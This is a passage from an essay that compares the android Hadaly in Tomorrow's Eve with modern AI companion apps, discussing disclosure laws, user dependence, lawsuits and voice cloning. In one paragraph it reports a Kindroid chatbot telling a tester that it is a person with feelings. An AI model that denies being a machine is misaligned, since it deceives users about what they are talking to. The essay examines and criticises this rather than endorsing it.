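Browning (2026) lists lawsuits in New York, Texas and Colorado that allege harm from companion chatbots. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled a Florida mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. Ewald, who is suicidal, would be the kind of customer these cases concern, and Edison would have difficulty defending his promise to hand Ewald a pistol if Hadaly did not satisfy him.

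### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Edison deceives Ewald only briefly, and Ewald then keeps Hadaly knowing what she is. Many users of companion apps likewise know what their companions are. The rules of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI forbid members to discuss whether AI is sentient, and most members seem well aware that they are talking to software. Université Laval's *En relation avec un partenaire artificiel* (2026) describes Simon Kinkead's interviews with people who have artificial partners. For some, the relationship was a passing stage that did not rule out wanting a human partner. Kinkead was surprised by how many agreed to talk openly, and thinks some hoped that his research would reduce the stigma. People who volunteer for that reason are unlikely to be typical users, and anyone who believed that a chatbot was human would not have volunteered.

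The software can still contradict what the user knows. When one of the three testers reminded Victor, a character on the app Kindroid, that he was a paid service, Victor replied, "I'm a person with feelings and boundaries." The tester was not fooled, but Čupková and colleagues suggest that the denial may be part of what the customer is paying for.

Disclosure laws are meant to protect users who might be fooled. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires an operator to give clear notice that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. When the operator knows the user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Such a rule would have stopped Edison from passing Hadaly off as Alicia, but it would not have changed Ewald's decision to keep her. It also requires little of an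 app that already advertises its characters to adults as AI girlfriends.

A relationship with an AI companion may be bad for users even when they know it is a machine. In a 2025 trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. All of them knew they were talking to a machine. Those who used it most each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use as much as resulted from it. ChatGPT is also a general chatbot, and people who seek out a romantic partner may respond differently.

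### The people behind the machine

The comparison with chatbots is weakest in the laboratory conversations, though readers may find it most tempting there. Those conversations don't predict conversational AI, because Hadaly's answers to Ewald's questions come from a woman, Sowana. A modern companion needs no such operator.

The people behind a companion app do most of their work beforehand, like the poets Edison paid. In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released an animated companion called Ani. Her character instructions, which soon appeared online, made her "crazy in love" with the user. The writers of such instructions decide what kind of partner the companion will be, but they do not choose each reply, and they are not listening to the conversation as Sowana is.

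Alicia has closer modern counterparts than Sowana does. In May 2024 OpenAI presented a ChatGPT voice called Sky that many listeners thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played Samantha in *Her*. Johansson said the company had repeatedly asked to use her voice and that she had never agreed. OpenAI said another actress had recorded Sky, but it withdrew the voice. Unlike Johansson, who could refuse and complain in public, Alicia never learns what Edison has made from her recordings.

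Mamoru Oshii's film *Ghost in the Shell 2: Innocence*, which opens with Edison's line about scientific love, also concerns copied women. Police investigate robot companions that have killed their owners and discover that the manufacturer made them lifelike by copying the minds of kidnapped girls.
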